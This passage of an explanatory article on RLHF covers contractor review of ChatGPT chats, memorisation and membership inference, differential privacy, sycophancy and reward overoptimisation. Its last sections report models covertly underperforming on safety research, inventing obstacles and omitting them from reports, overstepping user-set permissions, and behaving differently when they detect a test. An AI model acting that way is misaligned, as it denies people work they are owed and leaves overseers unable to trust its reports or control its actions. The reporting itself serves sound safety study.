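None of the filter's eight categories covers an illness, a debt or an affair. Even if the filter worked perfectly, a contractor could still read that the head teacher of a village school is being treated for alcoholism, and anyone who knew the village could identify the teacher. Masking can also remove information the rater needs. In OpenAI's example, the filter masks a product's launch date in a work email. A rater who saw only the masked email could not check whether ChatGPT had copied the date correctly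 into a reply.

### Defaults, opting out and notice

Most users have to act to keep their conversations out of this process. The setting that lets OpenAI use conversations to improve its models is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT, and off for business and education accounts. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that opting out applies to new conversations, and International Business Times Australia reports that contractors may still review the older ones. Users can also choose a temporary chat, which OpenAI does not use for training.

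When a user deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already removed identifying details and separated the conversation from the account, or must keep it for legal or security reasons. A thumbs-up may also override the opt-out, under the OpenAI policy that Mireshghallah and Li quoted.

Cox asked OpenAI where it had told users that people might read their conversations. The company did not answer, but after the article appeared it pointed to a help page. OpenAI's current help page on consumer data lists the reasons authorised staff and service providers may see users' content, including to improve its models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI also asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

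Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* established that OpenAI's notice was at least two years old. The company had therefore disclosed the practice, but users would have to look for the notice, and a person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably did not imagine a contractor reading them. Google tells Gemini users more directly that humans may review some saved chats. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review for users who have the relevant setting switched on. Press accounts differ on whether those users must turn it on themselves. International Business Times Australia calls it opt-in, while Tom's Hardware writes that such settings are on by default in every chatbot it could think of.

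The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that collects personal data to inform the people the data is about of who will receive it. A recent European case weakens one argument OpenAI might make, that its contractors receive anonymous text. The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors and passed some of the comments, without names, to the accountants Deloitte. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them, not on whether Deloitte could.

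The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm commentary *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (Clifford Chance, 2025) notes that the GDPR has the same definition of personal data and the same transparency duties. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, concludes that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their conversations. This seems right, since OpenAI can link a conversation to an account even if a contractor cannot. The ruling does not decide whether a help page fulfils the duty to inform users. The judges also considered a person's opinions to be closely linked to that person, which suggests that a user's written complaint about an answer may be personal data.

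No court has yet decided how these rules apply to ChatGPT. Constantin mentions that Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for using personal data without an adequate legal basis, but a Rome court had annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the Irish regulator had become responsible for OpenAI before the Italian one reached its decision. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the privacy rules. In the United States, two users filed a proposed class action two days after Cox's article. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Konnath's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (2026).

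### Can a model repeat its feedback data?

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* tests whether Google models that fill in missing code can reproduce their feedback data. For two tests, the researchers had Gemini Ultra, a large model, write 6,554 short Python programs, so that no real person's information was at risk.

For the first test, the researchers removed one line from each of about 3,500 programs. They counted an example as memorised if a model could fill in the missing line almost exactly. For the second, they took nearly 3,000 programs that open a file. In about half of them, they replaced the file's location with one of 100 invented paths that looked personal, such as a research folder under somebody's full name. Each path appeared in about 15 programs. They labelled the altered programs as good and the rest as bad, so that the reward model would learn to favour the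 personal-looking paths.

Code is repetitive, so a good model may complete a line correctly without having seen it. The researchers therefore excluded very short targets and those that closely resembled something in the prompt. They counted an example as memorised only if the trained model came within a 10 per cent edit distance of the original and a control model that had never trained on these programs did not.

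They then trained one Gemini Nano model, with 1.8 billion parameters, directly on the programs with supervised fine-tuning. For another, they used the full programs only to train the reward model, and the policy saw just the prompts during reinforcement learning. They also trained two Gemma models with IPO, a variant of DPO.

| Training | Removed lines memorised | Personal-looking paths memorised |
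|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning, Gemini Nano | 17.6% | 50% |
| RLHF with the programs in the reward model, Gemini Nano | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The first two rows are a fair comparison because they use the same model and data, and the difference is very large. The paths result is especially reassuring. The researchers did what they could to make the reward model score those paths highly, and they succeeded, yet the policy never produced one in the test. The same was true in a further run where the reward model was trained only on the path examples and the KL penalty was weak.

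The researchers also tested larger models, another code dataset and two natural-language datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In every case, they found signs of memorisation in very few of the reward model's training examples.

### Why a score carries so little text

In supervised fine-tuning, the model receives the correct next token at every position. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes up to 15 bits of information, so a 64-token passage can convey up to 960 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answer and receives a single score for it. A score with 16 distinguishable levels conveys at most 4 bits, however long the answer is.

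Those few bits also carry information only about text the policy has written. Suppose a reward model has memorised a ten-digit phone number that the policy has never seen, and gives a high score to any answer that contains it. The policy has to produce the number by chance before it can receive that reward, and each random guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right.

The KL penalty makes this even harder. The formula for the best policy implies that, at β = 0.5, an answer with a starting probability of one in ten billion needs a reward about 11.5 higher than the alternatives to reach even odds. Most reward models do not score one particular phone number that far above everything else.

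The protection would fail if the reward model gave partial credit. If each correct digit raised the score a little, a policy could in principle find the number one digit at a time, in about a hundred well-chosen attempts instead of billions. The reward model's training neither rules out partial credit nor encourages it, because the loss depends on the scores of whole answers. The policy can learn broad preferences much more easily, because these show up in many different answers. In one run of the code experiment with a weak KL penalty, the policy learned to output only "#", the sign that begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40 to 50 per cent of the lines in the programs used for the removed-line test. The researchers had labelled all of those programs as good, so the reward model had probably learned to give comments high scores.

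Direct preference learning trains the policy on the text of the chosen answer itself, as DPO's loss function shows. This probably explains why IPO memorised so many of the removed lines. The researchers conclude that RLHF is safer than direct preference learning for sensitive feedback. The difference is about twentyfold for the removed lines. One method was tested on Gemma and the other on Gemini Nano, which is unlikely to account for the entire difference, but nobody ran both methods on the same model.

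The evidence about personal-looking paths is much weaker, since IPO memorised only 0.6 per cent of them. This is puzzling because under direct fine-tuning the model memorised the paths far more often than the lines, as one would expect when each path appeared about 15 times, but under IPO it memorised the lines more often. So IPO does not simply behave like fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and a developer could not predict from this experiment how often it would leak a real user's details. KTO also trains the policy directly on rated answers, so the same concern applies to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though the researchers did not test it.

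### What survives from fine-tuning

The protection applies only to data that the policy never trains on directly, and most RLHF starts from a model that has been through SFT. In a separate run, the researchers fine-tuned Gemini Nano on the programs first and then applied RLHF with other data. The fine-tuned model had memorised 319 of the removed lines, and it could still reproduce 43 to 47 per cent of them after RLHF.

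The researchers write in the abstract that such examples remain memorised "in the majority of cases", but the figure for the removed lines is a little under half. That figure covers only outputs that stayed within 10 per cent of the original. A model whose output falls outside that range may still have the line stored, as the Enron experiment showed for email addresses.

The results for the personal-looking paths depended much more on the KL penalty. The fine-tuned model produced the paths in 54.8 per cent of its completions. After RLHF, the rate was the same with the strongest penalty, but fell to 46.8 per cent with a medium penalty and 12.6 per cent with the weakest. "Majority" is therefore accurate for the paths at the two stronger settings. A stronger penalty preserves more of the paths because it keeps the policy closer to the starting model, including whatever that model has memorised.

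However, weakening the penalty is not a good way to remove personal information, because it gives the policy more freedom to exploit the reward model, as the run that produced only "#" showed. It also made the policy more likely to memorise the prompts used in reinforcement learning, although this risk was small. Even with the weakest penalty, the policy memorised fewer than 0.5 per cent of its prompts after 70 passes through the data, and the rate stayed below 1 per cent for the larger Gemini Pro.

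Sensitive conversations seem fairly safe when a developer uses them to train a reward model, but not when it uses them as examples for SFT. According to OpenAI's policy page, ChatGPT improves through further training on users' conversations, but this doesn't specify the stage of training. If a contractor rewrites a poor answer and the developer adds the result to the SFT data, the conversation loses the protection of affecting the model only through a score.

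All these tests measure whether a model will complete a training example when given the surrounding text, and they count only its most likely completion. A model could still reveal a memorised detail in different words or in a less likely answer. The researchers also knew exactly which strings were sensitive because they had invented them. A developer working with real conversations would not have a list of the sensitive strings.

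### Can someone tell whose preferences a developer used?

A model can harm someone's privacy without repeating a word of what they wrote. Suppose a company trains a model on feedback from patients at an addiction clinic. Anyone who can show that a person's conversation was in the data learns that the person was a patient. Researchers call this membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given piece of data was in its training set.

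In the code experiment, a reward model that had trained on the programs clearly separated the good file paths from the bad ones, while one that had never seen the programs gave both groups almost the same spread of scores. Someone who had a few of the programs and could query both models could probably tell which one had trained on them. Most companies keep their reward models private, but some publish them for other developers to use.

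A model trained with DPO acts as its own reward model, so it can reveal the same information. Training widens the gap between the implied rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, usually more for pairs in the training data than for similar pairs the model has not seen. An unusually large gap therefore suggests that the pair was in the training set. If a tester does not know which answer the rater preferred, the sign of a large gap may reveal it. When the answers concern a political or religious dispute, the rater's preference may be more sensitive than either answer.

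Feng and colleagues tested such an attack in *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) and found that models trained with DPO were more vulnerable to it than models trained with PPO. The code experiment gives reason to expect this, since PPO never trains the policy on the preference data itself.

The danger has practical limits. An attacker must already have the conversation, or something very close to it, so the most likely attackers are people such as a former partner or an employer who has seen part of it. The inference is also often wrong when few of the suspected conversations were in the training data. Suppose a test flags 60 per cent of the conversations that were in the data and 10 per cent of those that were not. If only 1 per cent of the suspected conversations were in the data, about 94 per cent of the flags will be wrong. An attack therefore needs a very low rate of false alarms to be useful,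 and its average accuracy is a poor guide to how serious it is.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits membership inference and memorisation together, whatever method an attacker uses. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of training data that differ in a single record. A random training procedure $M$ is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

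$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance δ. Developers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of records. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The table shows the worst case the guarantee allows when δ is zero. The last column is for a phone number that a model would produce by chance once in ten million answers if it were trained without the conversation containing that number.

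| ε | Best possible accuracy at guessing whether a record was used, starting from even odds | Most records an attacker can detect with 1 false alarm in 1,000 | Highest chance of producing the phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.3% | 1 in 3.7 million |
| 4 | 98% | 5.5% | 1 in 183,000 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 1 in 3,400 |

At ε = 8, the guarantee provides almost no protection against someone working out whether a person's data was used in training, although it still makes the model unlikely to repeat the phone number. These are upper limits on what an attack can achieve, and real attacks usually achieve less. But if a developer advertises differential privacy without giving ε, users can't tell how strong the guarantee is.

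Developers usually achieve the guarantee with capped, noisy updates, as Szep and colleagues did with the hospital records. The same guarantee covers anything computed from a differentially private model without going back to the data. This is an advantage for RLHF, because a developer can train the reward model privately and then use it to score millions of answers without weakening the protection of the preference data. The users' prompts need their own protection if they also appear in SFT or reinforcement learning. If the same conversations are used in several stages, the stages' values of ε add up under the simplest accounting. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method for making all three stages private and reports competitive results with small models from the GPT-2 family.

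A developer who only wants to hide the raters' choices can use a simpler method. Before training, a program keeps each choice with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ and otherwise reverses it. At ε = 1, it keeps about 73 per cent of the choices and reverses the rest, so nobody can be sure what a particular rater chose.

In the phone-number example, 82 per cent of raters preferred the refusal to the disclosure. After the reversals, only 65 per cent of the recorded choices favour the refusal, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.6 instead of 1.5. The developer knows how often the program reverses a choice and can correct for this, but would need about seven times as many comparisons to estimate the preference as precisely as before. The conversations would still be in the data, unprotected.

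### One conversation or one person?

The definition depends on what counts as a record. If each record is one conversation, the guarantee hides whether that conversation was in the data. Someone who has rated 200 conversations has much weaker protection. Under the simplest accounting, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each conversation becomes ε = 200 for that person, which offers no meaningful protection. The figure of 200 is realistic, since InstructGPT's developers used up to about 200 requests from each customer.

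To protect people instead of conversations, a developer has to limit the combined influence of everything one person contributed. This requires more noise, as a simple survey shows. Suppose $n$ people each vote on 200 pairs of answers, and a developer publishes the share of votes for the first answer in each pair. One vote can change a share by $1/n$, and the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/(n\varepsilon)$. To protect a whole person at ε = 1, the developer has to divide that privacy budget among the person's 200 votes.

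| People voting | Noise when ε = 1 protects each vote | Noise when ε = 1 protects each person |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.5 percentage points | 707 percentage points |
| 40,000 | 0.004 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |

Protecting each person in a group of 40, about as many as the contractors who rated InstructGPT, would require enough noise to obscure the votes, while in a group of 40,000 the noise would have very little effect. More careful accounting reduces the noise, but the size of the group still matters. A company that learns from a huge number of users can therefore protect each of them with much less loss of accuracy than if it relied on a small team of raters. The method also matters. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) finds that randomly reversing choices works acceptably for protecting single comparisons but poorly for protecting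 everything a person contributed, and proposes a more accurate alternative.

Differential privacy has had mixed results in tests on real language models. In the hospital experiment, it worked well for the small model in the milder test, but in the stricter test it reduced the number of names by only 29 per cent for the small model and 13 per cent for the larger one. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the records directly, so the figures do not show what developers would give up by making a reward model private. A model would also produce common names whether or not any particular patient's record was in the data, so the small reductions do not mean that the privacy guarantee failed.

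Differential privacy doesn't protect conversations from contractors, who read them before training begins. It also protects the people who contribute data better than the people they write about. If a hundred users ask a chatbot about the same neighbour's arrest, removing any one user's data leaves ninety-nine accounts of the arrest. The model could learn the neighbour's name and what happened without violating the privacy guarantee for any user.

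## Why does a higher reward not guarantee the intended behaviour?

Unlike differential privacy, which gives a bound that holds whatever an attacker tries, RLHF gives no comparable guarantee about how a model will behave. This is because several steps separate what people want from what the model does in use, and each can go wrong, as the example of the private phone number shows.

| Step | What can fail | Example |
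|---|---|---|
| From what people want to what raters approve | Raters miss errors, enjoy flattery or overlook someone's interests | A user gives a thumbs-up for the number, and its owner has no vote |
| From approval to the reward model's scores | The reward model learns something that merely accompanies good answers | It gives a high score to any answer that mentions privacy |
| From scores to the policy | Training finds answers that score well without being good | The policy gives out the number and adds a paragraph about privacy |
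| From training to use | The policy meets a situation that training did not cover | As an email assistant, it forwards a conversation that contains the number |

### Do raters prefer answers that agree with the user?

Raters may approve of a bad answer because it convinces them, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, or because it pleases them, as probably happened with the GPT-4o update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looked for sycophancy in Anthropic's public data on helpfulness by measuring how well each of 23 features predicted which of two answers a rater preferred. Other things being equal, answers that matched the user's views were somewhat more likely to be chosen, but so were truthful answers.

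However, agreement is often the right response, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count it as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. They used an AI grader to judge whether each claim was valid and to rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human labels about 92 per cent of the time. The researchers then compared preferred and rejected answers in three collections of human preferences.

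| Preference data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

The preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where the user was right. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer. In Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries, the gap for such claims was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable answer. Sycophancy in preference data therefore seems to depend a good deal on whom a developer asks and how.

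A weak preference can have a large effect after training. In Anthropic's data, the more agreeable answer won 35.5 times for every 24.9 times it lost. If two answers differed only in how agreeable they were, the best policy would turn even odds into two to one for the agreeable answer at β = 0.5, and four to one at β = 0.25. This is only an illustration, because agreeable answers usually differ in other ways and may deserve to win. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any models on the human preferences.

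Researchers trained language models with an AI judge, using 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric for each value. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers used GRPO to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on each rubric, and trained another copy on a rubric that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the original values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of tests, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained on the opposite values. The rate was higher for all 20 of the original values. For 20 values picked at random, the difference went in both directions, so a kind-sounding rubric can encourage sycophancy, but AI judges do not always do so.

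Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user to the prompt, just before the question, caused the largest increase in inappropriate agreement. Across 14 commercial and open models, the rate ranged from 0.2 to 47.9 per cent without any information about the user. The profile raised it by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Because the users were invented, these figures do not show how often real users encounter the problem. They suggest that a model may pass a test for sycophancy and then do worse in a product that stores information about its users.

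### How can the score rise while quality falls?

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even when raters judge sensibly. If most of the users' claims in the data are correct, raters are right to prefer answers that affirm those claims, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model may learn to associate agreement itself with reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this as a general limitation of RLHF, which often learns what correlates with people's feedback instead of what causes it.

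Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when answers are optimised too far for such an imperfect score. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised answers to score well on the smaller models and tracked how the 6-billion-parameter model scored them.

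They did this in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n, which samples n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods the true score rose at first and later fell, although the smaller model's score was still rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the true score well:

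$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ measures how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that improvement. For best-of-n, quality peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For PPO, quality peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

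The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The table uses this formula in an example with invented constants, $a=1$ and $b=0.2$.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

In this example, choosing from 16 answers achieves about four-fifths of the largest possible gain. Choosing from 60,000 gives a worse result than choosing from 1,400.

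Random errors in the score cannot explain the fall in quality. Suppose the score is the true quality plus noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, but a higher score still predicts a better answer. For quality to fall as the score rises, the relationship between them has to change on answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example that if longer answers were always better in the data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. They had seen policies give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

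Reward models were more robust when they were larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, whereas training on the same ones four times did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, which started lower, but both policies' true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

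The KL penalty did not change the true score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can keep a policy from moving too far from the starting model, but it does not improve the policy's true score at a given distance.

They also calculated the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues had done with robots and Atari games. If a developer divides training into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the true score should rise by $b\,d\log k$. This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round, an assumption the researchers did not test.

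The experiment captures only the errors that a reward model makes in predicting its raters. The rater was a large reward model whose scores were treated as correct by definition, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes people make when they are flattered, tired or misled. With human raters, quality could start to fall sooner than in these curves.

### What later experiments changed

Overoptimisation also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for PPO also fitted these methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the results but did not eliminate overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

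Gao and colleagues had not found a clear rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove, for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve, that

$$\text{gain}\le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $s$ is the spread in quality, $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is on average about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the ceiling on quality, but it can increase overoptimisation.

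To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of truth and trained much smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The largest achievable gain grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, against 57 per cent for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels had been changed at random, though the fit was a little looser.

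By this rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. Doubling the ceiling at 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion. A developer with more data can also let the policy move further from its starting model, but the sensible KL divergence only about doubles over the same range. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and no people were involved, so developers can't treat these numbers as exact. But they are a good reason not to expect more of the same feedback to solve the problem.

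### Failures in the leading models of 2026

Even if every reward in training is correct, a policy can still fail later, because different habits can earn the same rewards. One policy might withhold phone numbers whenever sharing them would be wrong, while another might withhold them only when somebody asks for them directly. If every training prompt is a direct request, both policies earn the same rewards.

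The leading models of 2026 sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend. But these models have been through many stages of training, so the behaviour cannot be attributed to RLHF alone.

Guessing is the easiest to measure. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, developed for the company Artificial Analysis. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for admitting that it does not know. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. In November 2025 this rate was 88 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

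A year later, rates varied widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis reported 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

Knowing more does not make a model guess less. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers, 68 per cent, but an overall score of only 46, which implies that about 22 per cent of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that about 59 per cent of its answers were right and 5 per cent were wrong.

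The way developers grade answers may explain part of the difference. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of guessing a fact correctly. If training gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing earns 0.1 on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Under Artificial Analysis's scoring, the same guess loses 0.8 on average. Human raters could also encourage guessing if they prefer confident answers they have no time to check. The test results do not show which of these happened in any particular model.

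OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a failure that is much harder to notice. Staff found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles when they asked for help with safety research. To test this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, only names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety version and 16 per cent in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

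When OpenAI excluded open refusals, the gap narrowed only to 5 points. When it also excluded every case where the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that the model's reasoning did not reveal.

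The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points during it. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training rated quietly reduced help above both an open refusal and the full work. Such an error can make behaviour worse as the reward rises, but OpenAI could not establish that the grader caused the gap. OpenAI also suspected one SFT dataset. Subtracting the parameter changes from that dataset removed the gap, but further experiments did not show that the dataset alone was responsible.

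In most of the sessions where staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra underperforming, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the problem, according to a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. A grader that sees only a plausible report of the work has even less evidence. OpenAI acknowledges, in documentation quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that its later GPT-6.2 models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work.

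Correcting one fault can also make another worse. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users had set. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company finds it hard to train an agent to persist through obstacles without overstepping its permissions.

It is also hard to show that a model has no such faults. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions to "low", from "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The evaluation group METR reviewed this rating in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly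 because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic acknowledges that its models sometimes recognised that they were in a test and behaved differently, and that they may do this more often than researchers can detect (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

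### Which problems can better practice solve?

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) distinguish between problems that developers could solve by doing RLHF better, such as careless or unrepresentative raters, and fundamental problems that require other methods. The fundamental problems include tasks that are too hard for people to judge, the use of one reward function for people who disagree, and the exploitation of an imperfect reward. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers should combine RLHF with other safeguards rather than give it up.

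Theoretical work supports calling the exploitation of rewards fundamental. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, apart from trivial cases, a developer can optimise one reward without any risk of lowering another only if the two rank all policies in the same order. No learned reward model is likely to achieve this.

An imperfect reward can still be useful. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, quality improved considerably before it fell, and larger reward models and more data raised its peak. Aouad and colleagues also mention studies in which cautious scoring or combining several reward models reduced overoptimisation. But a developer has to know when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the true score at every step, whereas a developer has to keep asking people to judge the outputs, and their judgement may be wrong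 in the same way as the reward model's.

For tasks that people cannot judge well, developers can use programs that check answers, or experts who examine each step. These methods work, but they replace or supplement ordinary raters' overall approval, so they support the view of Casper and colleagues more than they refute it. Other sources of reward also have faults, as shown by the grader that favoured GPT-6 Astra's quiet underperformance.

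Disagreement between people is partly a practical problem, since the results from Community Alignment suggest that choosing different raters and instructions can remove much of the preference for unwarranted agreement. But a single score still has to favour one side of each dispute, and better sampling of users would not take into account the preferences of the phone number's owner.

Developers can often correct a failure in new situations once they have a test for it. The hallucination rate of Google's leading model fell from 88 to 11 per cent in about a year, though nothing published shows which change in training caused the drop. But OpenAI built a test for covert underperformance only after staff had noticed that their work was not getting done.
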